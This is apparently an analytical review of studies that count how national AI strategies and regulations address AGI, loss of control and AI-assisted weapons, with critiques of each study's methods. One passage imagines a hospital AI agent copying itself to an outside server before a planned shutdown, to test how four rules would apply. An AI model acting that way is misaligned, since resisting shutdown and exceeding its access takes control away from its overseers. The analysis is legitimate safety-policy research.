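The researchers can't defend the absence of the British strategy on the ground that it isn't a law, because the corpus also contains strategies, action plans, voluntary guidance and a discussion of a withdrawn Canadian bill. There is some reason for their selection, since the paper is mainly about regulation, and a recent rule is more relevant to that than a strategy from 2021. A finding that no AI law in eleven countries uses the term AGI would be useful, and it might well be correct.

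### Searching for the terms

India's strategy allows a direct test of this claim because it is in the corpus, comes from an official body and is in English. NITI Aayog published the *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* in June 2018. The document describes itself as a discussion paper that lays the groundwork for a national strategy, but Koundouri and colleagues list it as the strategy itself, as most people do.

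The table below gives the number of exact matches in the first 52 pages, which include the chapter that explains what AI is. The totals for the whole document may be higher because a later chapter covers ethics and security. The table also includes Canada's June 2026 strategy for comparison, although it is too recent to be in the corpus.

| Term | India, 2018 (first 52 pages) | Canada, 2026 (whole text) |
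|---|---|---|
| "artificial general intelligence" | 0 | 0 |
| "AGI" | 0 | 0 |
| "general AI" | 5 | 0 (plus one false match) |
| "strong AI" | 3 | 0 |
| "superintelligence" | 2 | 0 |

All ten Indian matches are on one page of the introductory chapter, where NITI Aayog describes narrow AI, such as the chess computer Deep Blue, as limited to a single task or a set number of tasks. It describes general AI as able to complete a wide range of tasks in a wide range of environments, and superintelligence as the point at which general and strong AI surpasses human intelligence, "if it ever does". It adds that nobody has yet claimed to have developed general AI and that most experts think it is a long way off.

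A simple count of AGI mentions in policy texts would treat them all the same, whether they define the term, state an ambition to build AGI or warn of a risk. Eight of the ten Indian matches are part of definitions or headings, and the other two are about how far away general AI is, so none expresses an ambition or concerns a risk. The sentence in the British strategy is about risk, and the aims that SCSP attributes to the two Beijing institutes are ambitions.

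A search for these five terms would also miss a relevant passage on page 22, which contains none of them. NITI Aayog writes there that AI is still many years from human-like consciousness, and concludes that India should treat AI as a way to improve existing processes. The passage is relevant because a judgement about how far the technology will go affects the advice.

The claim in Koundouri and colleagues' conclusions holds for these 52 pages if it is read literally, as a statement about the abbreviation "AGI". The version in the abstract is less well supported, because India's strategy defines general AI and estimates how far off it is, though a definition in an introductory chapter arguably doesn't amount to addressing the issue. A complete test would also cover the other English texts on the list, including Norway's 2020 strategy and the interim report that Japan's AI Strategy Council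 published in February 2025.

### The missing definition

Koundouri and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They write that AGI has no consistent operational definition, meaning one that would let an observer test whether a system qualifies. They add that their paper doesn't account for this, so it is difficult to tell whether current policies deal with AGI adequately. The caveat appears in the discussion section but not in the abstract, where most readers will see the claim.

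Whether the five Indian matches count as mentions of AGI depends on how much weight a coder gives to a difference in definitions. In their introduction, Koundouri and colleagues describe AGI as AI with general cognitive capabilities comparable to or beyond human intelligence. NITI Aayog's general AI only has to handle a wide range of tasks in a wide range of environments, which brings it "much closer to human intelligence". As with general-purpose AI, a versatile chatbot might meet NITI Aayog's definition but not the one Koundouri and colleagues use.

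The term "strong AI" matches general AI less closely. NITI Aayog uses it for a machine that thinks as a human does, with a conscious, subjective mind. By that definition, a system could outperform people at every kind of office work and still not be strong AI if it had no conscious experiences. Other policy texts use the term for human-level ability. A researcher who adds "strong AI" to the dictionary will find more passages, but some will be about consciousness.

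### Strategies from 2025 and 2026

More recent strategies do not always discuss AGI more openly. *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Government of Canada, 2026) contains none of the five terms in the relevant sense. The only match for "general AI" is in a description of an institute that supports "general AI literacy".

Canada's strategy came out on 4 June 2026 and includes more than C$2 billion in spending, according to Global Government Forum's *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty* (2026). It focuses mostly on getting businesses to adopt AI, training people and reducing dependence on foreign computing. But it also covers the most capable systems, under names other than "general AI". The government promises to work with frontier AI companies to protect Canadians and critical systems from cyber and national security threats from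 advanced AI. It also commits $50 million to expand the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which is to track emerging risks and evaluate models.

The strategy also has a page on two Canadian organisations, including LawZero, a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025. LawZero develops AI that is meant to oversee the autonomous systems of the leading laboratories. The government writes that this work puts Canada at the centre of efforts to keep increasingly capable AI "aligned with human interests". This is close to the concern behind the British phrase "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", but the Canadian wording does not mention AGI.

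Ranking the Canadian and Indian strategies by number of matches would put them in the wrong order for most purposes. India's has ten genuine matches for general AI but proposes nothing about it in the pages searched. Canada's has none, but it funds an institute to evaluate advanced models and promises to support research on making them safe.

One phrase in the Canadian text could produce a false positive in a keyword search. The government reports that half of Canadians regard AI as a threat to humanity, and a dictionary that includes "threat to humanity" would flag this as a mention of existential risk. But the figure appears in a passage on why so few Canadians use AI with confidence, and the government concludes that low literacy and low trust are holding back adoption. It neither endorses nor disputes the public's fear.

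A single strategy can't show what governments in general now write. In *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, written for the American research organisation RAND, Mazarr and Agachi (2025) surveyed existing AI strategy documents to draw lessons for a future American one, and set out six archetypal strategies the United States could work from. They describe the AI Action Plan of July 2025 as a wide-ranging outline of short- and medium-term steps to preserve American advantages. In their view, plans of this kind don't fully consider the challenge of the technological revolution that Mazarr and Agachi expect, and a national strategy should cover AI up to and including AGI and superintelligence.

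Their survey was meant to inform American strategy, not to measure how often governments mention AGI, so it neither confirms nor refutes the count of zero that Koundouri and colleagues report. It also makes a different criticism. It calls for a comprehensive strategy for a change that could alter the balance of power between countries, and adding a paragraph on AGI to a list of near-term measures would not meet that demand.

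## Where do loss of control and weapons risks appear in policy texts?

A search for the term "AGI" can miss government instructions to check whether an AI system obeys a stop command or helps people build a weapon. Schwab and colleagues looked for duties of this kind in twenty jurisdictions and found them mainly in EU rules for developers of large models, in texts under which public authorities should watch for risks, and in ethics guidelines from the United Arab Emirates. Most of their example texts are not national AI strategies.

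The study, a working paper from August 2026, has separate categories for loss of control and CBRN uplift, unlike the topic models and the ten-keyword count. A low number in either category is therefore evidence of how little the texts discuss that risk.

### Twenty jurisdictions and 101 texts

Schwab and colleagues study "AI middle powers", which they define as jurisdictions that matter as markets or regulators but have no frontier model developer. Their threshold for a frontier developer, taken from Californian law, is 10^26 operations of training compute (the total number of calculations used to train a model). Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada fall below this threshold, according to outside estimates.

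The sample covers the EU, France, Germany, the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Israel, the United Arab Emirates, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa, India, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Taiwan, Australia, Canada, Brazil, Chile and Peru. It deliberately excludes the United States and China, so the counts leave out California's 2025 law on frontier models, which imposes duties explicitly tied to "catastrophic risk". The researchers chose jurisdictions for regional spread and for languages they could read, and they warn against generalising to other countries.

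The 101 relevant texts found in these jurisdictions are statutes, regulations, guidance, codes of practice, ethics principles, bills and national strategies. Only 20 are binding law. The count for each risk isn't broken down by type of text, so we can't work out how many of the provisions come from strategies.

The study normally treats each section of a text as one provision. It recorded 382 provisions on at least one of four matters: assessing large-scale risks, testing AI systems, prohibiting certain uses or capabilities (and monitoring for breaches), and reporting serious incidents. A sentence that only acknowledges a danger doesn't qualify. The British government's 2021 sentence on non-aligned AGI requires no action, so on its own it presumably wouldn't count.

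Counting by section also affects the totals. A section that lists six risks counts once, while a code that covers one risk in six sections counts six times. Schwab and colleagues acknowledge that their numbers show where rules are dense, not how strong those rules are.

### How the search treated the two risks

The researchers put each candidate text through an eight-step flow chart. A text could qualify by defining general-purpose AI, or a type of it such as generative AI, or by including provisions that respond to risks specific to general-purpose AI. A provision on either loss of control or CBRN uplift was enough, because the researchers regard both risks as inherent in advanced general-purpose models and absent from narrow ones.

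They also looked for these two risks before applying the general test. Otherwise, a text that uses only the term "AI" might fail that test before anyone read its paragraph on pathogens. Checking in this order is a sensible way to raise recall for rare subjects, which topic models tend to miss.

Under this rule, however, a general text on AI gets into the corpus if it has a provision on loss of control, while a similar text that deals only with discrimination may stay out. The two risks therefore probably make up a larger share of this corpus than of AI policy as a whole, which makes the low counts more striking.

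However, the rule applies only to texts that the researchers had already found. The search terms they list are names for general-purpose AI and words such as "audit", "testing" and "serious incident". None refers to weapons or to shutting a system down, though the researchers say the list is incomplete. Their search might therefore have missed a biosecurity regulation with one clause on AI-designed pathogens.

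The Council of Europe's convention on AI is the only binding international treaty on the subject, and Schwab and colleagues found neither loss of control nor weapons risks in it. Eight of the jurisdictions in the sample negotiated or signed the convention, but it gives none of them a provision on either risk.

### When does an absence count as confirmed?

Schwab and colleagues record a confirmed absence for each of the four areas in which they find no provision. Most studies leave a blank instead, so a reader can't tell whether anyone looked. Before an absence is recorded, a researcher must check every class of source for the jurisdiction, including official gazettes, statute databases and the websites of the responsible ministries and regulators. An outside expert must then see the results and not point to a further text. If the team couldn't complete the search, it marks the entry "coverage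 uncertain".

South Africa is the clearest case of absence. The researchers found no qualifying text there, and an expert agreed. The only candidate was a draft national AI policy, which the government withdrew in April 2026 before adopting it. South Africa therefore had no relevant provision in force or pending during the search, though officials there may still have written about advanced AI.

The dataset contains 205 confirmed absences, but the rule as stated allows at most 80, one for each of four areas in twenty jurisdictions. The paper's overview table shows only 25 gaps, even with New South Wales, Dubai and Dubai's financial centre on separate rows. Most of the 205 must therefore refer to something smaller than a jurisdiction, presumably single texts, so it would be misleading to quote the number as 205 findings about governments. The paper is also inconsistent on Taiwan, which has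 some coverage of testing according to the table and none according to the text.

For catastrophic risk, the bigger limitation is that the dataset records absences by area, not by risk. It shows that Canada has no duty to report serious incidents, for example, but readers have to infer from the counts that Canada has no provision on CBRN uplift.

The extraction method is also a bigger concern for absences than for positive findings. Of the 587 records (382 provisions and 205 absences), the researchers produced 116 by hand and 471 with Claude Opus, a language model made by Anthropic. Of those 471, 98 came from translated text. A researcher checked every value the model proposed against the original source. This should keep precision high, because it catches passages the model flagged wrongly. It helps much less with recall, because checking the model's proposals doesn't reveal the sections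 it missed. The outside experts provide some protection against these omissions, but they are more likely to notice a missing law than a missing paragraph.

### The counts for risk assessment

The figures for each risk come from the first of the four areas, duties to assess large-scale risks. A provision can name several risks, so it may be counted in more than one row.

| Risk | Provisions that name it |
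|---|---|
| Cross-cutting (risks in general) | 29 |
| Fundamental rights | 21 |
| Cyber | 21 |
| Democracy or manipulation of society | 15 |
| Loss of control | 11 |
| CBRN uplift | 11 |
| Concentration of power | 5 |

The paper appears to cover about 63 risk-assessment provisions, though it doesn't state the total. Its counts for each jurisdiction add up to 29 provisions that place the duty on a public authority, and it puts their share at 46 percent. On that estimate, loss of control and CBRN uplift each appear in roughly one in six provisions, about half as often as fundamental rights. A provision can name both, so the number that name at least one could be from 11 to 22.

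Five of the eleven loss-of-control provisions apply before a developer releases a model, and all five are in EU texts. Another four place the duty on public authorities, and none of the authorities' duties applies before release. The paper doesn't locate the remaining two. The pattern is similar for CBRN uplift, where six provisions apply before release, five in EU texts and one in AI Verify, a voluntary testing framework from Singapore. Three place the duty on authorities, including a Taiwanese framework of July 2026 under which the authorities for each sector are asked to classify AI risks in fifteen domains.

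The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess systemic risks. The detailed list of those risks is in the 2025 code of practice, which binds only the companies that have signed it, so even the strongest group of provisions is partly voluntary.

Some of the EU's lead may come from the study's design. Schwab and colleagues based their four areas and severity thresholds on the AI Act and on OECD and G7 work, and they say that the EU's good coverage partly reflects this. The objection is weaker for the two risks themselves, because their definitions come from the International AI Safety Report and a 2025 expert meeting, the Athens Roundtable, and a loss-of-control clause from any country would have met them. It is stronger for the finding about where the provisions appear, because requiring developers to assess systemic risk before release is a very European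 approach.

Outside the EU, the United Kingdom names the widest range of risks, but only in texts that make recommendations and only where the state itself does the monitoring. Fewer than a quarter of the provisions in the sample require anyone to share assessment results with a named authority, so in most cases an organisation that found a danger could keep the finding to itself.

A law can also cover the models most likely to cause a catastrophe without naming the catastrophe. South Korea and the EU are the only jurisdictions in the sample that have passed laws requiring developers to assess risk before release. South Korea's rules for the most powerful systems apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations that also meet two conditions, on how advanced they are and how severe their effects could be, but the act names neither loss of control nor CBRN uplift. The coders assigned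 a risk only where a specific passage supported it, so they counted the Korean duties as cross-cutting. A developer that follows these duties might well test whether its model resists shutdown, but that test wouldn't appear among the eleven.

### Four wordings for one risk

Texts that do address loss of control describe it in very different ways. Schwab and colleagues give four examples, and "loss of control" isn't the operative phrase in their description of any of them:

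| Text | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Ethics instruments, United Arab Emirates | AI must not autonomously hurt or deceive humans |
| AI Assessment Framework, New South Wales (2026) | Limits on self-replication, and kill switches that work in real time |
| AI Governance Guidelines, India (2025) | Human approval before an AI system takes critical actions on its own |
| Code of practice for general-purpose AI, EU (2025) | The developer must not proceed if its risk process rules this out |

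The four texts share no threshold or trigger, as Schwab and colleagues note, so the same incident could be covered by one and not another. Suppose an AI agent that manages a hospital's computers copies itself to an outside server shortly before a planned shutdown. The Emirati wording might not apply, because nobody has been harmed, unless hiding the copy counts as deception. The Australian limits on self-replication would apply if the hospital belongs to the state government. Under the Indian guidelines, someone would have to decide whether copying is a critical action. The EU's code would place responsibility earlier, on the developer that assessed the underlying model and went ahead.

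The texts also differ in status. The Australian framework is mandatory for one state's agencies, while the main Emirati ethics text, from December 2022, is not binding. India's guidelines, which the coders classified as a strategy document, are the only text of the four that comes close to a national AI strategy.

Tests that would detect either danger appear even less often. The researchers found 136 provisions on evaluating AI systems or checking claims about them. Only four call for controllability testing, which examines whether people can stop or override a system and whether it resists shutdown. Three are in the New South Wales framework and one is in the Indian guidelines. Two provisions call for human uplift testing, which measures how much more a person could do with a model than without it, for example in trying to make a nerve agent. One is in the EU's code and the other is in a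 2024 document on the approach of what is now the UK's AI Security Institute. Most of the provisions that name a test don't specify what result would count as a failure.

### What do these governments prohibit?

Schwab and colleagues found 127 prohibitions. Of these, 90 ban a use of AI, such as scraping photographs of faces; 24 ban an AI ability regardless of how it is used; and 13 ban a harmful outcome. Only one prohibition concerns AI help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none concerns the ability to carry out cyberattacks. All but one of the prohibitions in the EU, Brazil, the United Kingdom and Taiwan deal with manipulation, children's safety, or human rights and justice.

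More prohibitions concern loss of control than weapons, and loss of control accounts for more than half of those in the remaining, more dangerous domains. But nearly three quarters of the loss-of-control prohibitions are in texts from the United Arab Emirates, so the result depends heavily on how the coders read those texts. A rule that AI must not autonomously hurt people could refer to a system that escapes correction, or equally to a badly designed delivery robot that people can switch off at any time. On a strict reading of the study's definition, some of the Emirati prohibitions might not count, which would greatly reduce the total.

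Bans on abilities are also less often legally binding than bans on uses (about a fifth compared with about half). No prohibition in the dataset sets a level of ability at which it takes effect, so a regulator trying to enforce a ban on dangerous abilities before a model's release would have no agreed measure to test against.

The researchers explain the pattern by legal tradition. Prohibitions are common where criminal or online-safety law already covered the conduct, and ministries only had to extend that law to AI. They had no comparable statute to extend for a model that resists shutdown. This explanation is convincing for loss of control but less so for weapons, because most countries already ban biological and chemical weapons. Those bans apply whether or not AI was used, and they are outside the corpus because they don't mention AI. Legislatures may have seen no need for a separate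 ban.

The study also excludes all texts on defence and national security, with good reason. Governments keep many of these texts secret, so a researcher can't tell an unpublished rule from one that doesn't exist. But the exclusion affects weapons risks more than loss of control. Rules for keeping an AI office assistant under control would mostly be civilian, while the agencies that deal with nerve agents and pathogens are often part of the security services. The finding of a single CBRN prohibition therefore applies only to published civilian rules that address AI. It doesn't show that these governments have given little thought to AI and weapons.

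### American documents in the AGORA collection

The United States is missing from that sample, but the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA) covers it in some depth. AGORA is a collection of AI laws, regulations, standards and similar documents at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It held several hundred documents when it opened in July 2024, according to *Introducing AGORA*. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) have since used a language model to rate how far each document covers 24 risks. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* presents the results for more than 1,000 documents, from a copy of the collection made on 23 March 2026.

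Most of the documents are American, and the majority are federal. The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that the results don't represent AI governance worldwide. Neither weapons nor AI systems with goals of their own are among the five risks with the least coverage, which are AI welfare and rights, risks from several AI systems interacting, the devaluation of human work and culture, concentration of power, and environmental harm.

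It is hard to say how reliable the ratings are. Mylius, Slattery and colleagues (2025) first tried the method on over 950 documents in *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*. CSET's summary of that pilot, also titled *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, reports that they compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents and chose Claude Sonnet 4.5. The summary gives no figure for how well the model agreed with the reviewers, and the MIT team says a systematic validation study is still under way. For comparison, *Unmitigated?* (2026) used a model to look for the same 24 risks in company documents and reports a Cohen's kappa between 0.64 and 0.88, but only for whether a passage acknowledges any AI risk.

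Six documents are too few to test how well the model identifies a rare category. If about 5.6 percent of documents mention a risk, six documents picked at random have a 71 percent chance of containing no example of it (0.944^6). The test would then show only that the model can leave the category empty. The model also appears to have seriously misread at least one term. An earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* told readers to disregard the high ranking of "governance failure" because the model hadn't interpreted the term well enough.

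In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) used the ratings for 684 federal documents whose last major activity was between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. The model had rated each document's coverage of a risk as none, minimal (no more than a few sentences, with no specific measures) or good (an explicit description of measures, typically a paragraph or more).

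| Risk | Documents that mention it | Of these, good coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 73 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human goals or values | 38 | 10 |
| Risks from several AI systems interacting | 9 | 1 |
| AI welfare and rights | 0 | 0 |

None of these categories is the same as loss of control or CBRN uplift. The category for AI pursuing its own goals is closest to loss of control, but it includes any system that acts against its designer's wishes, even if people can still switch it off. The weapons category also covers malicious software, so a bill on computer crime could count. In an appendix, Hung and colleagues swap the descriptions of the weapons and fraud categories. This is probably a layout error, but if the model used the swapped descriptions,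 the total for weapons would be 160.

The MIT team also found that the model tends to flag coverage where there is none, particularly in documents with a lot of governance language. These false positives distort rare categories far more than common ones. Suppose the model finds every true mention but wrongly flags 2 percent of the other documents. Of the 38 documents flagged for AI pursuing its own goals, about 25 would be true mentions and 13 would be false, a precision of 66 percent. For security weaknesses, the same error rate would make only about 7 of the 332 flagged documents false, a precision of 98 percent.

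The 684 documents include bills that never passed, and each counts as much as a major executive order, so the 38 do not represent 38 positions of the American government. They are still a reason to give less weight to Koundouri and colleagues' zero for the United States, which rested on only two memoranda. Even if a third of the 38 are false positives, about two dozen federal documents mention AI systems that act against human goals or values.

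## How do the findings differ between regions?

The results differ between regions, but most of the differences are weak evidence about the governments because the studies used different methods. For Africa, researchers read whole strategies and rated them. For the Arab states, researchers used a program to score terms from a list that doesn't include "risk". For India, researchers ran a topic model on 37 sections of text. Only Schwab and colleagues used a single set of categories to look for loss of control and CBRN uplift in several regions, and they left out the United States and China.

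### African strategies and speeches

Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, compared what African governments write about the opportunities of AI with what they write about its risks. They collected 35 speeches, press releases and public statements that ten governments and the African Union issued between 2023 and 2026, or about three per speaker. They also collected the national strategies or policy frameworks of thirteen countries and the African Union that were public by mid-2026. (Their introduction gives the number of countries as twelve, but their ratings cover thirteen.)

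The researchers considered a topic model and automatic classification but decided that the texts were too few and too varied in length, genre and language, so they read each document in full. This works better for a rare subject, because an attentive reader will notice a single paragraph that a topic model would miss.

They divide AI safety into two kinds. Proximate safety covers harms from systems already in use, such as disinformation, election manipulation, surveillance, algorithmic bias and cybercrime. Structural safety covers dangers that may grow as systems become more capable, such as a few states or companies holding AI-enabled power, weaker democratic accountability and human oversight, and advanced systems whose goals conflict with human welfare.

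Loss of control would mostly count as a structural risk under this definition. Neither description includes CBRN uplift, so the essay provides no evidence on AI-assisted weapons. Even loss of control fits the structural category only loosely. Iluobe and Selvan match that category to the part of MIT's AI risk repository on social, economic and environmental harms, especially the centralisation of power and failures of governance, but the repository lists AI systems that pursue their own goals in a different part.

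The table shows how they rated the safety content of the two sets of texts:

| Safety rating | Strategies | Speeches and statements |
|---|---|---|
| High | Morocco, Nigeria | Morocco |
| Medium-high | African Union, Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda | African Union, Kenya, South Africa |
| Medium | South Africa | Ghana, Nigeria, Rwanda |
| Low | Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal, Zambia | Côte d'Ivoire, Ethiopia, Uganda, Zambia |

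All fourteen strategies received the top rating for their emphasis on economic development. Iluobe and Selvan found that when governments discuss safety, they mostly write about disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and jobs. The researchers call sustained engagement with structural risks "largely absent" from both sets of texts.

### What does a "high" safety rating mean?

A high rating means that concerns about ethics, governance and risk management are prominent in the text, whether or not it discusses catastrophic risk. Iluobe and Selvan point out that Nigeria's strategy, one of the two with a high rating, has a formal framework for assessing and categorising risks. A strategy could also earn that rating with a long chapter on data protection.

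According to the methods section, the coding distinguished between proximate safety, structural safety and minimal engagement with either. The published ratings merge these categories into one scale from low to high, so a reader can't look up what the researchers found on structural risks in any particular country. The central finding rests on a few paragraphs that don't quote the strategies, and the essay doesn't list the documents.

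The wording of that finding also varies. Structural risks are described as "largely absent" in the results section, but in the conclusion they are "seemingly given no attention at all" in existing policy and strategy frameworks. The second claim is stronger, because a single paragraph about structural risks in one strategy would refute it but not the first.

Some of Iluobe and Selvan's classifications could reasonably have been different. Kenya's strategy identifies platform power and data colonialism as problems, and they cite this as an example of attention to proximate risks. But they classify concentration of power and technological dependency as structural risks, and these are hard to separate from platform power and data colonialism. A second coder might have recorded Kenya as discussing structural risks.

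Iluobe and Selvan report no figure for agreement between coders, so we don't know how often two readers would have given the same rating. Even perfect agreement would do little to support the main finding. If both coders record "no structural risk" for all fourteen strategies, the observed agreement and the agreement expected by chance are both 1, so Cohen's kappa is 0/0, which is undefined. A better test would mix in a few texts known to discuss loss of control, such as the British strategy of 2021, and check whether both coders notice the discussion. Iluobe and Selvan also argue in the essay that African governments should pay more attention to structural risks, so ratings from someone with no stake in the result would be useful too.

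The text of Iluobe and Selvan's essay doesn't always match their ratings for strategies. They group South Africa with the countries that put more emphasis on governance and Ethiopia with those that focus on adoption, yet they rate Ethiopia's strategy above South Africa's. The grouping does fit their ratings for speeches, where Ethiopia is low and South Africa is medium-high. In 2026 the Ethiopian prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, said that "our slumber worries me more than AI", which is consistent with a low rating. Citations of the essay's findings on Ethiopia therefore need to specify whether they refer to the strategy or the speeches.

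Nine countries and the African Union appear in both sets. Five of the ten have the same rating in both, Ethiopia, Ghana, Nigeria and Rwanda score lower in speeches, and only South Africa scores higher. In this sample, a government's plan usually rates at least as high on safety as its public statements. We might have expected the opposite, since a minister risks little by giving a warning in a speech.

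Iluobe and Selvan may also have based their South African rating on the draft policy that the government withdrew in April 2026, which has no official standing. Their rating doesn't contradict the confirmed absence that Schwab and colleagues recorded for South Africa, because Schwab and colleagues looked for specific provisions, while Iluobe and Selvan rated how prominent safety was.

Morocco looks most promising for a follow-up search. Iluobe and Selvan write that it has gone further than any other African country in emphasising the risks of advanced AI, in both its policy framework and its public statements, but they don't say which risks.

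### The African Union's strategy

The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, which its executive council adopted in Accra in July 2024, can be checked directly because it is in English and in the corpus. The first 55 pages include the chapters on risks, on governance and on safety and security. They contain none of the terms "artificial general intelligence", "AGI", "general AI", "strong AI", "superintelligence", "existential risk", "extinction" or "loss of control", and they don't mention chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The later chapters, on regional cooperation, global governance and implementation, may still mention one of these, most plausibly in the part on global governance.

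Two passages in the African Union's 55-page strategy come close to addressing catastrophic AI risk. One of them, in a list of earlier African initiatives on page 19, describes a 2021 resolution of the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights. The resolution calls on member states to "maintain human control over AI" and to make this a human rights principle. This is a very general demand to prevent loss of control, but the strategy reports it as background and doesn't repeat it in any of its recommendations.

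The other passage, on page 54, is about war. The African Union writes that the military risks requiring attention include "autonomous weapon systems or the broader weaponisation of AI". It adds that a complex AI system could wrongly predict a conflict, leading each side to adopt a more threatening posture in response to the other. This could be catastrophic even if every system followed its instructions. But the strategy doesn't say how large the harm might be, so a strict coder would record a military risk rather than a catastrophic one. The strategy recommends an expert group on AI, peace and security, and more African participation in international talks.

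Other provisions might cover catastrophic risk without naming it. The African Union wants an independent regional ethics board to review applications from research groups that plan to develop "novel, large-scale AI systems" with a potentially significant impact on African societies. These would presumably include a model that might resist shutdown, but also a continent-wide system for scoring loan applicants. The African Union also calls for African-led research into the short-, medium- and long-term risks of AI, but doesn't specify the long-term ones.

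Comparison is harder because the same term can refer to different risks. The African Union's strategy explains safe and secure AI almost entirely in terms of information security, which means keeping intruders out, preventing data leaks, and detecting and fixing breaches quickly. Its "structural risks" category covers gender inequality, job displacement, the AI divide and intellectual property, whereas Iluobe and Selvan put job losses under proximate safety. A search for "structural risks" would therefore find the phrase in the strategy, but none of the dangers that Iluobe and Selvan use it to describe.

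Two other phrases could produce false matches in a text search. The table title "AI Alignment with African Aspirations" refers to the African Union's development goals, not the goals of AI systems. The strategy also uses phrases such as "digital skills in general and AI skills in particular", and removing function words, as Papyshev and Yarime did, would leave the words "general AI skills" side by side.

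Iluobe and Selvan write that structural concerns remain peripheral in the African Union's strategy. That seems right for advanced systems with goals of their own, but it is less convincing for the rest of their category. The African Union warns that foreign AI may undermine national sovereignty, that a handful of companies hold most of the data on Africans, and that election manipulation and unlawful surveillance threaten democracy. These passages are short, but they are about dependency, concentrated power and democratic erosion. So "largely absent" fits AI that escapes human control better than it fits structural safety as Iluobe and Selvan define it.

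A researcher who relied on the OECD database summary would miss these details. The English summary in the OECD's entry for the strategy, *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), mentions risk only in the words "minimise risks". The entry went online on 13 May 2026, almost two years after the African Union adopted the strategy.

### Arab strategies and a word list without "risk"

In *National AI Strategies and Preparedness in the Arab Countries*, written for the Arab Monetary Fund, Bendob (2026) asked whether Arab governments' ambitions match their capacity. He analysed one document each from six Gulf states (Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman) and from Egypt, Jordan, Lebanon, Morocco and Algeria. The texts from Algeria, Lebanon and Morocco are general digital strategies, which may devote only a chapter or so to AI. He identifies the documents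 only by file names such as "Egypt_AI_Strategy.pdf", without years or languages, so readers can't tell which of Egypt's two strategies he used.

For capacity, he took an index from the International Monetary Fund that scores countries on digital infrastructure, human capital, innovation and regulation. For ambition, he drew up a list of more than 100 terms under the same four headings and scored them in each strategy with a statistic called TF-IDF (term frequency times inverse document frequency):

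TF-IDF = (uses of the term / words in the document) × log(number of documents / documents that contain the term)

The second factor gives more weight to terms that few documents contain, which makes the statistic much better suited to rare subjects than a topic model. Suppose one of the eleven strategies is 20,000 words long and uses "existential risk" three times, while no other strategy uses it. With natural logarithms, the score is 3/20,000 × log(11/1), or about 0.00036. If the same strategy uses "transparency" 30 times and nine others also contain the word, its score is 30/20,000 × log(11/10), or about 0.00014, so "existential risk" would rank higher despite appearing a tenth as often.

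The program counts only the terms on its list, which has no term for AGI, existential risk, loss of control or weapons, or even the word "risk". The terms closest to danger are "security", "safety standards", "oversight", "liability", "algorithmic bias" and "job displacement". A paragraph on AI evading human oversight and a paragraph on parliamentary oversight of a budget would each add one to the count for "oversight" under regulation and ethics.

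Bendob illustrates the value of TF-IDF with "data sovereignty", which would score highly if it appeared prominently in only one country's strategy. That term isn't on his list, so its score would be zero. The analysis may also have missed "job displacement". The list appears in an appendix as Python code, with no comma between "administrative culture" and "job displacement". Python joins two pieces of text into one when no comma separates them. If Bendob ran the code as printed, the program searched for "administrative culturejob displacement" and couldn't find either phrase.

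Under the formula, a term that all eleven strategies contain should score zero, because the logarithm of 11/11 is zero. But "digital transformation" ranks near the top, even though most or all of the strategies presumably contain it. The software may have used a common variant of the formula that avoids zeros.

Digital infrastructure gets the most emphasis, and terms about regulation and ethics rank somewhere in the middle. Countries that score lower on the index tend to write more about the areas where they are weak. Bendob acknowledges that he measured how prominent terms are, not their meaning or context. This is a reasonable way to compare development priorities, but it provides no evidence about whether strategies address catastrophic risk, because the study doesn't score the word "extinction".

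Most of the loss-of-control prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues found were in texts from the United Arab Emirates. The only Emirati text in Bendob's corpus is the national AI strategy, and his list of terms includes none for loss of control. The two studies therefore describe the country differently, but both can be accurate.

Egypt and Morocco belong to both the Arab and the African samples, so combining the samples would count both countries twice. Iluobe and Selvan rate Egypt's strategy low on safety and Morocco's high.

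### Seven Indian documents

Sumit, Buragohain and Singh (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Governance as Policy Discourse*, studied how the Indian government writes about AI. They retrieved 260 documents from official websites, judged about 40 relevant and chose seven to analyse, which they divided into 37 sections. The seven are the 2018 national strategy, two papers on responsible AI from 2021, three reports from 2025 on growth, jobs and inclusion, and a committee report on cybersecurity, safety, law and ethics.

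The seven documents do not include India's AI Governance Guidelines of 2025, in which Schwab and colleagues found a loss-of-control provision. The guidelines seem to meet the selection criteria, since they are a national document about governing AI. They were also the Indian text most likely to produce a finding on catastrophic AI risk.

Sumit and colleagues used BERTopic to model topics and required at least ten sections per topic, so their 37 sections could form at most three topics. Yet they list six themes, which they say they produced by merging a larger number of clusters. They also set the program to describe topics in phrases of two or three words, but the published keywords are single words such as "governance" and "consent". The themes apparently come more from the researchers' own reading than from the settings they report.

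The theme closest to catastrophic risk has the keywords "security", "misuse", "risk" and "cyber". Passages on AI-designed pathogens and on stolen passwords would probably both fall under it. This theme appears in relatively few sections, mostly those on governance, regulation and protection.

None of the six themes reflects the 2018 strategy's page on general AI and superintelligence. This omission is understandable because the passage is short and the researchers weren't looking for it.

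They also scored each section for language about risk and opportunity, using two word lists that the article doesn't include. Forewords, introductions and strategic sections leaned towards opportunity, while sections on regulation and security leaned towards risk, roughly as their headings suggest. The risk score measures only how much of a section consists of risk words, so it can't distinguish bank fraud from an epidemic.

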